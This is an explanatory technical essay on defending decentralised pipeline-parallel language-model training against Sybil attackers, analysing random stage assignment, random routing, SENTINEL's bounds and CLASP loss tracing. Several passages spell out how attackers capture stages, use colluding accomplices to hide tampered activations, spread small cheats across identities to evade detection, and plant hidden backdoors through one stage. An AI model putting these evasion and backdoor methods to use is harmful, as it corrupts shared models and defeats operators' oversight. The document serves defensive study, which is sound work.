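# Random assignment of peers to stages and random routing as defences against Sybil attackers in pipeline-parallel training

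## How strangers train one model in stages, and what an attacker wants to control

Pipeline parallelism is a method for training a neural network that is too large for one machine. A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which transforms the output of the layer below. Engineers split the stack into blocks of consecutive layers, called stages, and put each stage on a different machine. Each machine needs memory only for its own stage, and different stages can work on different batches of data at the same time. Companies have long used the method inside datacentres, where they own all the machines and connect them with fast cables. More recently, research groups have used it over the internet, on machines that belong to strangers.

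Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report a run of this kind in *Agora*. Over 40 days, 330 contributor machines, mostly consumer GPUs on ordinary internet connections, trained a language model with 8.6 billion parameters. The operator, Pluralis Research, cut the model into seven stages, and no contributor ever held all of it. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times during training. Pluralis screens newcomers before admitting them, but afterwards has no privileged access to their machines.

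An attacker who gets enough machines into the right stages of such a run could ruin the model or tamper with it. One proposed defence assigns each newcomer to a stage at random and sends each small batch of data along a random route. Researchers disagree about how much this helps, and one of the two measures may even do harm.

### One microbatch in a run of 128 peers

A run with p = 16 stages and d = 8 replicas of each has N = dp = 128 peers. A peer is one identity taking part in the run, normally one machine with a GPU. Replicas are peers that hold the same stage and the same weights, the adjustable numbers that training changes. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) tested a method for catching cheats on a run with the same p and d, using a small language model with one layer per stage, 128 rented cloud machines that stood in for strangers, and 32 trainers. A trainer is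 a process that holds no weights, but picks a peer at each stage and carries the data from one to the next.

A trainer starts with a microbatch, a small batch of data that passes through the stages as one unit (four passages of text in that test). It sends the microbatch to one of the eight peers at stage 1, which runs its layers and returns the activations, a long vector of numbers for each word or word fragment. The trainer keeps a copy and sends the activations to one of the eight peers at stage 2, and so on up to stage 16, where a peer predicts each next word and compares the predictions with the real text. The result is the loss, a number that is high when the predictions are bad.

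The trainer then takes the microbatch back down through the stages. At each stage, it sends a peer the input that the stage received on the way up and the gradient of the loss with respect to the stage's output, which shows how changing each activation would affect the loss. The peer kept nothing from the first visit, so it repeats its earlier computation and then calculates two gradients. It stores the gradient for its weights and returns the gradient for its input, which the trainer passes to the stage below. A microbatch therefore needs 32 exchanges between trainer and peers, two per stage.

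A microbatch's path is the sequence of peers that handle it, one per stage. In Agora, the backward pass follows the same path in reverse. Dolatabadi and colleagues say that an older system, SWARM, can send the backward work to different peers, because the trainer holds everything those peers need.

Peers process several microbatches between weight updates. In the 128-peer test, an update came after 512 passages, which is 128 microbatches, or 16 for each replica if all eight replicas of a stage are equally fast. By then the replicas have seen different data and have to be reconciled. Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues (2023) introduced SWARM in *SWARM Parallelism*. In SWARM, the replicas average their gradients and all take the same step. In Agora, each replica takes its own step, and every 20 steps the replicas average a rotating 5% of their weights in the background. Under both schemes, an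 error in one replica's update spreads to the other seven.

### Fixed grids and pools

The standard datacentre arrangement is a fixed grid. Replica 3 of stage 5 always feeds replica 3 of stage 6, so the 128 peers form eight separate rows and a microbatch has eight possible paths. This works badly with unreliable machines because a row runs at the speed of its slowest member, and if one peer disconnects, the other fifteen in its row are idle.

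Ryabinin and colleagues replaced the grid with a pool of replicas for each stage. Any replica of stage 5 can send its output to any replica of stage 6, and a trainer chooses the replicas for each microbatch. Training continues as long as every stage has at least one peer. With eight replicas at each of 16 stages, there are 8<sup>16</sup> possible paths, about 281 trillion. Their rule for choosing, stochastic wiring, favours faster peers. They designed it for speed and fault tolerance, and the argument that it might also matter for security came later.

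Pools give the trainer considerable power, since it sees all the traffic and decides which peers handle it. Dolatabadi and colleagues therefore argue that the operator should run the trainers, and that it can afford to. They estimate that a trainer costs about $0.15 an hour, compared with $1.21 for a GPU machine that holds a stage. Pluralis Research's *Training Architecture*, a page of Agora's documentation, describes a version without trainers, in which each peer looks up the current members of the next stage and picks its own successor.

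### Why checks on gradients miss activations

Most research on training with untrusted machines concerns data parallelism, where every machine holds the whole model and works on different data. Each machine returns a gradient for all the weights. These gradients all estimate the same quantity, so a server can compare them and discard outliers. Krum and Bulyan are two well-known rules for doing this.

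*Position* (Lu, Dai and colleagues, 2024) gave an early explanation of why this does not carry over to pipelines. Its main reason is a "lack of comparable values". Peers at different stages compute different things, so nobody can usefully average or compare their outputs. Adding replicas of a stage helps less than one might hope, because the replicas work on different texts, and activations vary with the text more than gradients do. A peer also depends entirely on the output of the previous stage. If it receives a vector of zeros, it cannot tell whether someone tampered with the data, so it can do its own computation correctly and still produce a corrupted result.

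Pipeline training is also harder to check because it produces more results. In a data-parallel run with 128 machines, a server inspects 128 gradients per update. In the pipeline example, 128 microbatches with 32 exchanges each produce 4,096 results per update, any of which may be false.

Lu and colleagues proposed that each stage keep a copy of the previous stage's layers and repeat that stage's work. This catches tampering, but Dolatabadi and colleagues estimate that it halves training speed. Their method, SENTINEL, keeps a running average of the normal activations and gradients at each stage and flags peers whose results are too far from it. This adds little computation, but it cannot detect tampering with certainty and relies on most replicas in each stage being honest.

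Krum and Bulyan are still useful within a stage, when replicas average their updates, because those updates are comparable. Dolatabadi and colleagues tested each rule there, alongside SENTINEL, with three of every eight replicas malicious. The final validation loss (prediction error on text held out of training) was 3.87 with Krum and 3.88 with Bulyan, close to the 3.84 of a run without attackers. However, such rules cannot trace a bad update to its origin. If an honest peer at stage 7 receives corrupted activations from stage 6, it will submit a bad gradient, and a rule that uses only data from stage 7 will flag the honest peer.

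### What a Sybil attacker can hold

A Sybil attacker is one party that poses as many participants to gain more influence than one participant should have. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) applies this classical definition to federated learning, a form of data parallelism in which each party trains on its own data. The attacker's influence there is its weight in the average of the parties' updates, which grows with the number of identities it controls. In a pipeline, the stages those identities hold matter as much as their number.

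Let b be the number of malicious identities and f = b/N the attacker's share of all peers. In the 128-peer example, if strangers may join any stage, an attacker who can choose its stage needs four identities (3% of peers) to hold half of that stage and eight (6%) to hold all of it. If the same eight identities land in eight different stages, each of them faces seven honest replicas. Eight identities are easy to create where joining takes little more than a new key pair. Operators tend to be stricter about who may join which stage. Agora's contributors may join only the middle stages, and Dolatabadi and colleagues assume honest peers at both ends, where the training text enters and the loss comes out.

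Four degrees of control are worth keeping apart, because a defence can stop one and leave another untouched.

With eight replicas per stage, a single malicious replica handles about an eighth of its stage's microbatches, which lets the attacker damage training. The amount of damage depends on the attack. Dolatabadi and colleagues tested a fixed grid where two of the replicas in each stage were malicious and only a quarter of the attackers were active at any time. Without a defence, validation loss rose from 3.82 to 7.78 when attackers sent random numbers in place of activations, to 11.76 when they sent zeros, and only to 3.89 when they added some noise to the true activations.

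The effects of tampering varied more in an earlier experiment. In *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models*, Lu, Dai and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on a single pipeline while an attacker corrupted a stage in 30% or 70% of the training steps. Tampering with activations raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's perplexity, another measure of prediction error, from 53 to 989 at the lower rate and to 3,226 at the higher one. On a different dataset, perplexity fell from 35 to 29 at the lower rate. Lu and colleagues suspect that the clean model had overfitted, which would make that comparison a poor guide to how much tampering a run can tolerate.

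**Capturing a stage.** An attacker captures a stage by holding at least half of its replicas, which is four of eight in the example, and can then outvote the honest ones. It can pull the averaged weights in the direction it chooses and corrupt the standard that a check such as SENTINEL uses to tell normal from abnormal. The guarantee that Dolatabadi and colleagues prove for their method holds only if fewer than half of the replicas at every stage are malicious, a condition called the honest majority.

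An attacker who holds all eight replicas of a stage decides what that part of the model contains, and no honest copy remains to compare it with. Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) showed in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* that whoever controls one middle stage can plant a hidden misbehaviour in the whole model while its ordinary performance looks normal. The attacker can also halt the run by leaving, since a pipeline cannot skip a stage.

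An attacker with two identities in consecutive stages of the same path can use the second to hide cheating by the first. In the recomputation check of Lu and colleagues, stage 7 repeats the work of stage 6 and raises an alarm if the results differ. Stage 6 could try to evade this by reporting a false input with an output that matches it, so Lu and colleagues added a direct link from stage 5 to stage 7, which lets stage 7 check the input too. If the attacker also controls stage 7, it raises no alarm, computes its own layers correctly on the corrupted data, and passes the result to stage 8. Stage 8 finds no error when it repeats the work of stage 7, and its direct link for checking the input runs back to stage 6, which confirms the false data.

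An operator-controlled trainer closes part of this gap because it keeps the true inputs itself. In the version of Agora without trainers, a malicious peer could pick its accomplice as the next peer.

### Two measures and three views

Under random assignment, a draw that the peer cannot influence decides which stage it serves. This affects stage capture and outright ownership, since both require the attacker to gather its identities in one stage. Under random routing, each microbatch takes a newly drawn path through the stages. The draw may be uniform or weighted towards faster replicas. Routing affects which peers handle the same microbatch, but not which peers serve each stage.

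The Agora run used neither purely random assignment nor purely random routing. The operator sent each newcomer to a stage that was short of capacity, and trainers gave each microbatch to the least-loaded replica. *Agora*, the overview page of Pluralis Research's documentation, lists defence against attackers already inside a run as future work.

Random assignment is meant to spread an attacker's identities across the stages. If the attacker cannot choose which stages they join, even a modest share of all peers will rarely amount to half of any one stage. Dolatabadi and colleagues prove a result of this kind and give an explicit limit on how many malicious peers a run can tolerate.

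On a fixed grid, two accomplices in the same row can cover for each other on every microbatch that the row handles. Random routing changes the path for each microbatch, so accomplices seldom meet, and a cheat has to get its work past many different peers, most of them honest.

However, Dolatabadi and colleagues also warn that stochastic wiring is a "double-edge sword". A malicious peer on a fixed grid can corrupt only its own row, but under random routing its output can reach any replica of the next stage, so one undetected cheat may eventually contaminate them all.

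## The case that random assignment keeps every stage mostly honest

In the 128-peer example, an attacker with eight identities can take over a whole stage if it can choose where to place them. If the identities are assigned at random, the chance that at least four land in the same one of the 16 stages is about 0.7%. The operator gets this improvement without inspecting activations or knowing who the attacker is.

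That second advantage matters most to Dolatabadi and colleagues. An operator usually cannot tell in advance which peers are malicious, so it cannot deliberately spread them across stages. But it can assume an upper limit on their number and ask whether random assignment would leave every stage with an honest majority.

### Lemma 3.2 and its proof

Their answer is Lemma 3.2 of the SENTINEL paper. Suppose that b of the N = dp peers are malicious and that the operator assigns peers to stages at random. Let ε be the risk of failure that the operator will accept, such as 0.01. If

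b ≤ dp/2 − p√((d/2) ln(p/ε)),

then with probability at least 1 − ε, every stage has strictly fewer than d/2 malicious replicas. The first term is half of all peers, which no scheme based on majorities could exceed. The second is a safety margin for bad luck in the draw.

The proof starts with a single stage. Dolatabadi and colleagues treat each of its d replicas as malicious with probability f = b/N, independently of the others, so the stage has fd malicious replicas on average. An attacker captures the stage if the number reaches d/2, which is d(1/2 − f) above the average. Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far a sum of independent random draws strays from its average, puts the probability of this at no more than

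exp(−2d(1/2 − f)²).

The probability that the attacker captures at least one of p stages cannot exceed the sum of the probabilities for the separate stages, which is p times the expression above. This step, the union bound, holds even if the stages influence each other. They do, because an identity that lands in one stage cannot land in another. Setting the sum to at most ε and solving for f gives

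f ≤ 1/2 − √(ln(p/ε)/(2d)),

which is the lemma's condition divided by dp.

The independence assumption is a simplification. A real assignment distributes a fixed number of malicious peers, so each one that a stage receives leaves fewer for the remaining places. This is sampling without replacement. The lemma still holds because Hoeffding's inequality also covers this case, and the counts vary slightly less than they would with independent draws.

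Solving for d shows how many replicas each stage needs:

d ≥ ln(p/ε) / (2(1/2 − f)²).

The number of stages and the accepted risk have little effect on how many replicas each stage needs, because they appear only inside a logarithm. Halving the gap between the attacker's share and one half, however, quadruples the number needed. As d, the number of replicas per stage, grows, the tolerable share approaches one half. Dolatabadi and colleagues present as the lemma's main message that a system with more replicas per stage is more robust.

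### How many replicas the lemma needs

For p = 16 and ε = 0.01, ln(p/ε) is about 7.38. With eight replicas per stage, the condition becomes f ≤ −0.18, or b ≤ −23. Even a run without attackers fails this condition, so the lemma guarantees nothing for the example run. With 16 replicas per stage, the condition permits five malicious peers out of 256. This guarantee is trivial, because five peers cannot make up half of a 16-replica stage under any assignment.

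The lemma becomes useful when stages are much larger. By the same calculation, an attacker's share of 25% requires 60 replicas per stage, or 960 peers in total. A share of 37.5% requires 237 replicas per stage, or 3,792 peers. Doubling the number of stages to 32 would add only about six replicas per stage at the 25% share.

Part of this requirement comes from using Hoeffding's inequality, which is simple but loose. The Chernoff bound is tighter because it takes account of the actual value of f, replacing 2(1/2 − f)² with ½ ln(1/(4f(1 − f))). *An Efficient and Robust Committee Structure for Sharding Blockchain* (2021) applies a bound of this form to sampling without replacement. The Chernoff bound lowers the requirement from 60 replicas to 52 when the attacker's share is 25%, and from 237 to 229 when it is 37.5%. Summing the binomial probabilities exactly for each stage, instead of bounding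 them, lowers the requirement at 25% to about 40, which is still five times as many replicas as the example run has.

An operator with a fixed number of peers can also cut the model into fewer, larger stages. If the 128 peers formed four stages of 32 replicas, the lemma would hold with up to 24 malicious peers, or 19%. But each peer would have to store a quarter of the model, four times as much as before, which defeats much of the purpose of using a pipeline with consumer GPUs.

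### Exact odds with eight replicas

The lemma gives a sufficient condition, so a run that fails it may still be safe. For a run as small as the example, one can simply count. If 32 of the 128 peers are malicious, the probability that a given stage receives exactly k of them is

C(32, k) × C(96, 8 − k) / C(128, 8),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This is the hypergeometric distribution. Adding the terms for k = 4 to k = 8 gives 10.7%, the probability that the attacker captures that stage. The independent model in the lemma's proof gives 11.4%, so it errs slightly on the safe side.

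With 16 stages, the attacker captures 1.7 on average and at least one in 91% of draws. If the stages were independent, the chance of capturing at least one would be 84%. It is higher because the number of malicious peers is fixed at 32, so a stage that gets fewer than average leaves more for the others.

The same calculation for other numbers of malicious peers gives the following odds.

| Malicious peers out of 128 | Attacker's share | A given stage is captured | At least one of 16 stages is captured | A given stage is wholly owned |
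|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6.25% | 0.04% | 0.7% | less than 1 in a trillion |
| 16 | 12.5% | 0.9% | 13% | 1 in 110 million |
| 32 | 25% | 10.7% | 91% | 1 in 136,000 |
| 48 | 37.5% | 34.5% | almost certain | 1 in 3,800 |

In this run, the risk of a captured stage stays below 1% with up to eight malicious peers and rises to 1.2% with nine.

Random assignment makes it very unlikely that an attacker will own a stage outright. If the attacker controls 25% of the peers, the chance that it holds all eight replicas of a given stage is about 7 in a million, and the chance that it owns any of the 16 stages is about 1 in 8,500. An attacker free to choose its stages could have used the same 32 identities to own four stages outright or to capture eight. Random assignment therefore almost always leaves at least one honest replica in every stage, but with eight replicas per stage, the honest ones may well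 be in the minority.

An operator can prevent an attacker from owning every replica in a stage by keeping one machine of its own in each stage. Dolatabadi and colleagues recommend this for another reason, that volunteers may leave during a run. In their example, the owner of a 40-stage model starts training with one replica of each stage on its own machines, then admits seven public replicas per stage. The trusted replicas do little to stop an attacker from gaining a majority in a stage. In the 128-peer run, with one trusted replica in every stage and 32 malicious peers among the other 112, the chance that the attacker captures a given stage falls only from 10.7% to 10.1%.

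Reserving whole stages for trusted machines can make the other stages easier to capture. SENTINEL reserves the first layer and the last two, which leaves 13 of the 16 stages open to untrusted peers. If the same 32 malicious peers are all in those 13 stages, they make up 31% of the peers there instead of 25%, and their chance of capturing a given open stage rises from 10.7% to 20%.

The lemma also describes a single draw with equal stages, whereas a training run lasts for weeks and its membership changes. If a stage shrinks to four replicas, two malicious ones are enough to capture it, which happens about 26% of the time when the attacker's share is 25%. Each new draw gives the attacker another chance. An operator who reshuffles the peers daily for 40 days and wants a total risk of 1% has to cover 640 stage assignments instead of 16, which raises the requirement at a 25% share from 60 to 89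 replicas per stage. The calculations also assume that nobody can bias the draw, and they take f as given, although it depends on what identities cost.

### What the SENTINEL experiments tested

None of SENTINEL's experiments tested the lemma. Dolatabadi and colleagues fixed the number of malicious replicas in every open stage and chose at random only which replicas were malicious. The number was two out of eight in the basic tests, three out of eight in the harder ones, and six out of 16 in a larger grid of 256 peers, so every stage had an honest majority by design.

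Random assignment would seldom have produced these conditions. In the harder tests on the 128-peer grid, 39 of the 104 peers in the 13 open stages were malicious, an average of three per stage. A stage of eight loses its honest majority if more than three of its peers are malicious, so all 13 stages keep their majorities only if each gets exactly three. By calculation, that happens about once in a million random draws. The experiments are good evidence that SENTINEL works when every stage has an honest majority, but they don't test whether random assignment would provide one.

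In one experiment, half of the replicas in each stage were malicious for 30,000 training steps, and SENTINEL still caught between 86% and 92% of the attackers. However, only one malicious replica attacked at a time while the others in its stage behaved honestly, so the detector never faced a coordinated attack by half of a stage.

Coordination among attackers matters even when most replicas are honest. In another test, Dolatabadi and colleagues made three of every eight replicas malicious and varied the share of attackers who acted together. SENTINEL remained effective until about 60% of the attackers were coordinating, but beyond that it flagged many more honest peers as malicious. Their guarantee requires an honest majority, but in practice that may not be quite enough.

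### What fails when a stage loses its honest majority

SENTINEL's check works only if the running average for a stage reflects honest behaviour. If five of the eight replicas shift their results by the same amount in the same direction, and all eight results enter the average, it moves by five-eighths of that amount. The attackers are then three-eighths of the shift away from the average and the honest replicas are five-eighths away, so the honest replicas are the outliers. With four attackers, both groups are equally far from the average, and the data can't be used to tell which group is honest.

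Losing the honest majority in a stage is made more dangerous by a rule in SENTINEL for handling natural changes in activations. These changes occur during training and can make many honest replicas look abnormal at once, so if more than half of a stage's replicas look suspicious in the same step, SENTINEL treats this as a natural shift in the data. According to Dolatabadi and colleagues, training then continues without countermeasures, and the running average adapts to the new values. They acknowledge that a coordinated attack by more than half of a stage would be indistinguishable from such a shift and would fall outside the threats their method is meant to handle.

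This rule needs more than half of the replicas to be suspicious, so four out of eight do not trigger it. In the example with 32 malicious peers, a given stage has a 2.3% chance of receiving five or more, and at least one of the 16 stages receives that many in about a third of draws. That is much less than the 91% chance that at least one stage receives four or more, but it is still too high for a long and expensive run.

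The published pseudocode leaves some doubt about how much an attacker would gain. It raises a replica's violation count, and may ban the replica, before it checks whether more than half of the stage looks suspicious. It then clears the step's list of suspects but keeps the counts and bans. A malicious majority that sent wildly wrong results could therefore still lose its members, because the code bans a replica immediately for a deviation 100 times above the threshold, or after five smaller violations. An attacker who kept its deviations small would have a better chance of avoiding bans.

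The mathematical guarantee for training, which also depends on an honest majority, limits the harm from attackers who stay below the detection threshold. In the formula, the largest error they can cause in a stage's gradient is proportional to γ/(1 + γ), where γ is the malicious share of that stage. This factor is 0.2 at a share of one quarter and 0.33 at one half, so it does not jump when the attacker reaches a majority. The guarantee fails at that point because the attacker strongly influences what counts as normal, which makes the threshold unreliable.

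Robust averaging with rules such as Krum and Bulyan, the second line of defence, has the same weakness. If four of the eight replicas submit one kind of update and four submit another, a rule that uses only the updates cannot determine which four are honest. Dolatabadi and colleagues list the malicious shares assumed in eight papers on robust training, which range from 18.75% to 47.37%, all below one half.

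### Committee sizes in sharded blockchains

Blockchain designers faced the same problem earlier. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers, called validators, maintain together. To process more transactions, some designs split the validators into committees, each handling its own part of the ledger, called a shard. A committee is like a stage, since an attacker who controls enough of its members can falsify its shard.

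In *OmniLedger*, Kokoris-Kogias, Jovanovic and colleagues argue that validators must not choose their own shards, because an attacker could concentrate all its validators in one. They assign validators at random and calculate the risk much as in Lemma 3.2, with a binomial distribution for each committee and a union bound over all committees. Their committees have 70 members if the attacker controls 12.5% of all validators and 600 if it controls 25%.

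Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues also show what happens when committees are too small. Elastico, an earlier system, used committees of about 100 members in its experiments. If an attacker controls 25% of the validators, such a committee has a 2.76% chance of failing in each draw. For 16 committees over six epochs, they put the risk of at least one failure at 97%, although independent draws at 2.76% would give about 93%.

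These committees are larger than the stages in the earlier calculations partly because the agreement protocol inside an OmniLedger committee fails when about a third of the members are malicious. *Towards Scaling Blockchain Systems via Sharding* (2018) shows how much this threshold matters. If an attacker holds 25% of the network and each committee's failure probability must stay below about one in a million, a protocol that tolerates a third needs more than 600 members, while one that tolerates just under half needs 80. The gap between the attacker's share and the threshold is three times larger in the second case, and the required size depends on the square of that gap in the formula for d.

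RapidChain is the closest match to a pipeline, because it has 16 committees and each fails once half its members are malicious. In the talk *RapidChain*, Zamani (2018) described a network of 4,000 nodes in 16 committees of 250, with up to a third of all nodes malicious. Zamani, Movahedi and Raykova (2018), in *RapidChain*, estimate that such a network would run for more than 4,500 years before a failure. For the same numbers, the bound from Lemma 3.2 gives a probability of at most 1.5 in 100,000 that a single draw gives the attacker control of any of the 16 committees. Zamani's committee sizes also grow slowly with the network, from 145 members for 500 nodes to 250 for 4,000. *How to generate a fault-resilient network at a lower cost* (2023) also finds that committee size has to grow with the logarithm of the number of committees, as the lemma's ln(p/ε) implies.

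Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, also draws committees at random and changes their membership often. According to eth2book.info's *Part 2*, a guide to the system's design, a target minimum of 128 members protects them against capture. Committees can be this small because an attacker needs more than a simple majority to corrupt one. *RANDAOtage*, which analyses how an attacker might do so by biasing the draw, counts a committee as corrupted at two-thirds of its members. For an attacker with a third of all validators, the Chernoff bound puts the probability of reaching two-thirds of 128 places below one in ten trillion. The bound for reaching half is about 5 in 10,000, so a pipeline stage of 128 replicas, which needs an honest majority, would be far less secure than an Ethereum committee of the same size.

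Blockchain designers also accept much less risk than the 1% used for the training run. For a total risk of one in a million against an attacker with 25% of the peers, Lemma 3.2 would require 133 replicas per stage in a 16-stage run, which is in the same range as these committees.

Large committees slow a blockchain down because all their members check the same transactions. Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues measured 13,000 transactions per second with 1,800 machines in 25 committees, sized for a 12.5% attacker. They estimate that processing 4,000 per second against a 25% attacker would take about 4,200 machines in seven committees. In training, the replicas of a stage work on different microbatches, so each extra replica adds useful work, but it is difficult to find enough of them. A run with 16 stages and 133 replicas of each would need 2,128 peers at the same time, whereas Agora drew 330 contributor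 machines over its 40 days.

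## The case that random routing breaks up an attacker's path and exposes cheats

Random assignment spreads an attacker's identities across the stages, and random routing is meant to keep accomplices in neighbouring stages from always covering for each other. Supporters of random routing add that it helps identify cheats, because each peer works with many different partners, so repeated bad results can be traced to the one peer they have in common.

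### How often accomplices meet

Suppose that a trainer picks each peer uniformly and that a fraction f of the replicas at every stage is malicious. A path avoids malicious peers at one stage with probability 1 − f and at all p stages with probability (1 − f)<sup>p</sup>, so it meets at least one malicious peer with probability

1 − (1 − f)<sup>p</sup>.

For any two neighbouring stages, the probability that both peers are malicious is f². A path through 16 stages has 15 such pairs, but they overlap, so the chance that none of them is malicious is not simply (1 − f²)<sup>15</sup>. A recurrence gives the exact value. Let a<sub>n</sub> be the probability that n consecutive stages contain no two malicious neighbours. If the last of them is honest, which has probability 1 − f, the other n − 1 stages must be free of malicious pairs. If the last is malicious, the one before it must be honest, and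 the remaining n − 2 must be free of pairs. Therefore

a<sub>n</sub> = (1 − f)a<sub>n−1</sub> + f(1 − f)a<sub>n−2</sub>,

starting from a<sub>0</sub> = a<sub>1</sub> = 1. For 16 stages, the two formulas give the following results.

| Attacker's share | Paths with at least one malicious peer | Paths with two malicious neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 56% | 3.5% |
| 12.5% | 88% | 19% |
| 25% | 99% | 56% |
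| 37.5% | over 99.9% | 83% |

Real systems favour faster peers. The contest for IOTA routing algorithms described in Macrocosmos' *Ended*, for example, scored entries on speed alone. When routing is weighted this way, f must be the share of traffic that malicious peers handle, which may be larger than their share of identities.

These figures are no lower than those for a fixed grid. If the operator places peers on a grid at random and 25% are malicious, each of the eight rows has the same 56% chance of containing two neighbouring accomplices, so four or five rows will contain such a pair on average. Those rows are compromised for every microbatch they handle, and the other rows for none. Under random routing with eight replicas per stage, every pair of accomplices in neighbouring stages shares an average of one microbatch in 64, or two of the 128 in each update, compared with 16 if they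 were in the same row of a grid.

Random routing hurts an attacker more if it can choose its positions. On a grid, two identities placed one behind the other control two consecutive stages for an eighth of microbatches. Random routing reduces that to a sixty-fourth. The benefit shrinks as the attacker gathers more replicas in the same stages. With four of the eight replicas in each of two neighbouring stages, it controls both stages for a quarter of microbatches. If it owns every replica in both, it controls them for every microbatch. Random routing therefore depends on random assignment to keep the attacker's identities spread out.

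### Cheating before the next peer is known

Random routing also forces some attackers to cheat before they know whether an accomplice will check their work. In the SWARM trainer code that Dolatabadi and colleagues reproduce, the trainer looks for a peer at stage 7 only after stage 6 has returned its result. Suppose the run uses the recomputation check of Lu and colleagues, in which each stage repeats the previous stage's work. A malicious peer at stage 6 then goes unreported only if the peer at stage 7 is an accomplice. If a quarter of replicas are malicious, this happens a quarter of the time. If the peer cheats five times, the chance that an accomplice does the check every time is about one in a thousand.

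A patient attacker can avoid this risk by having the later peer cheat. If the peer at stage 6 works honestly, an accomplice at stage 7 can recognise the data, because the attacker can compare what its identities sent and received. The accomplice then substitutes a false input, and the peer at stage 6 confirms it when stage 8 checks. By cheating only in these cases, the attacker avoids detection and, with a 25% share, can still cheat in 56% of microbatches. Trainers run by the operator would stop this particular attack, because they keep the true inputs.

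Random routing stops an attacker from permanently controlling consecutive stages, but occasional control can be enough for an attacker who knows when it has it. Whether occasional control helps the attacker depends on how well the operator can detect cheats by other means.

### Tracing high losses to individual peers

The loss at the end of a path reflects the work of every peer on it. On a fixed grid, the loss cannot identify a cheat, because all 16 peers in a row handle the same microbatches and so have the same average loss. The operator learns only that something is wrong in that row. With random routing, an honest peer shares only some of its paths with the cheat, so the cheat's average loss should be higher.

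Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a detection method in *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)*. IOTA is a pipeline-training system that the company Macrocosmos built on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in tokens. Participants called miners each train one slice of the model. A central orchestrator assigns the slices and coordinates the run, and separate participants called validators check the miners' work.

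In CLASP (Contribution Loss Assessment via Sampling of Pathways), the orchestrator sends each sample along a random path and records the miners on it and the resulting loss. For each miner, a validator then averages the losses of all the samples that miner handled. Miners with unusually high averages are suspects. Quinque and colleagues liken this to Shapley values from game theory, which divide credit among players according to what each adds to the groups it could join. Their procedure is simpler, since it only compares averages.

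They illustrated it with a toy simulation of five layers with five miners each. Instead of running a neural network, the simulation drew each loss from a normal distribution with mean 4.5 and standard deviation 0.2, which they consider typical of early training. If the path included a malicious miner, the mean and standard deviation both rose by 10%. The malicious miners stood out clearly, and honest miners in the same layers as malicious ones scored lower than other honest miners.

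A calculation for a single malicious miner explains both results. Its average loss is 4.95, because every sample it handles has a raised loss. An honest miner in another layer shares a fifth of its paths with the malicious miner and averages 4.59. Honest miners in the same layer average 4.50, because a path uses only one miner per layer and so they never share one with it. The simulation confirms that the arithmetic works when cheating raises the loss. It assumed a rise of 10%, although Quinque and colleagues expect real cheating to raise the loss by much more.

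### How many samples it takes

An average of n losses has a standard error of σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of a single loss. If a cheat adds Δ to every loss, its average is expected to stand z standard errors above the normal level after

n = (zσ/Δ)²

samples. Suppose that the operator flags any peer more than three standard errors above normal. In the toy model, Δ is 0.45 and σ about 0.2, so the expected average passes the threshold after two samples. That gives only about an even chance of catching the cheat, because its measured average may fall on either side of the expected one. To catch about 98% of such cheats, the expected average should be five standard errors above normal, which takes five samples.

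By the same calculation, the operator would need 3,600 samples for an even chance of exposing a cheat that adds 0.01 to the loss, and 10,000 for a 98% chance. In the 128-peer run, each replica processes 16 microbatches per update, so the operator would expose the larger cheat within one update and the smaller one after 225 to 625 updates. These figures assume that the operator knows the normal loss exactly and that it stays constant, but in a real run the loss falls as the model learns.

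Detection also gets harder when there are many cheats, because they hide each other. In the toy model, the loss rises by 10% if a path includes any malicious peer, and a second one adds nothing. With 16 stages and a quarter of the peers malicious, an honest peer has a malicious partner on almost 99% of its paths, so its loss averages 4.944, against 4.95 for a cheat. Because the gap is only 0.006, even an obvious cheat needs about 13,000 samples, or roughly 800 updates, for a 50% chance of detection. If 5% of the peers are malicious, about 20 samples are enough. The five-layer simulation is too small to show this problem fully, but Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* describes a later IOTA run that split a model of 100 billion parameters into 16 stages.

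The result depends on how damage combines. If each malicious peer on a path added its own 0.45, the gap between honest and malicious peers would stay at 0.45, and about 30 samples would be enough even at a 25% share. Some loud attacks probably behave more like the toy model. For example, a peer that replaces its activations with zeros erases the work of earlier peers, so it makes little difference whether any of them also cheated.

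In such cases, an operator could look for clean paths, those with no malicious peers, instead of comparing averages. If a malicious peer always causes an unmistakable rise in loss, a single normal loss clears all 16 peers on the path. When 25% of peers are malicious, 1% of paths are clean, or about 1.3 per update. After 25 updates, each honest peer would have a more than 99% chance of having been on at least one clean path, and most of the peers still under suspicion would be malicious.

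Attackers can counter this by behaving honestly most of the time, which is effective when they have many identities. If 32 malicious peers each tamper with a random 2% of the microbatches they handle, together they corrupt almost 8% of all microbatches. Each malicious peer's average is only about 0.008 above that of an honest one, so an operator would need about 7,000 samples per peer, or some 440 updates, for an even chance of flagging it. A single identity that cheated every time would corrupt 12.5% of microbatches, but it would be caught almost at once. CLASP is therefore much better at catching one peer that always cheats than at catching a Sybil attacker who spreads the cheating across many identities.

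### Tampering that the loss of a path cannot reveal

The last stage computes the loss before the backward pass begins, so a peer that works honestly in the forward pass but sends false gradients in the backward pass leaves the recorded loss of that microbatch unchanged. The false gradients corrupt the weights of earlier stages, and averaging spreads the damage to all replicas of those stages. When the loss rises, it rises for every path, including those the attacker was never on.

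Such attacks raised the final validation loss from 3.82 to 10.63 in undefended fixed-grid tests by Dolatabadi and colleagues, in which peers replaced gradients with a vector of ones. Quinque and colleagues mention measuring the impact of gradients as well as losses, but their formal description of CLASP uses only losses. Attacks designed to leave the loss unchanged, such as hidden backdoors, would also escape it.

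SENTINEL inspects the gradients directly, and Dolatabadi and colleagues tested it with random routing in the 128-peer run. Each of the 32 trainers kept its own running averages, but they shared a count of each peer's violations. Random routing helps because it lets many trainers observe every peer. One malicious peer at layer 12 started to attack at around step 2,150, and the trainers then flagged and banned it.

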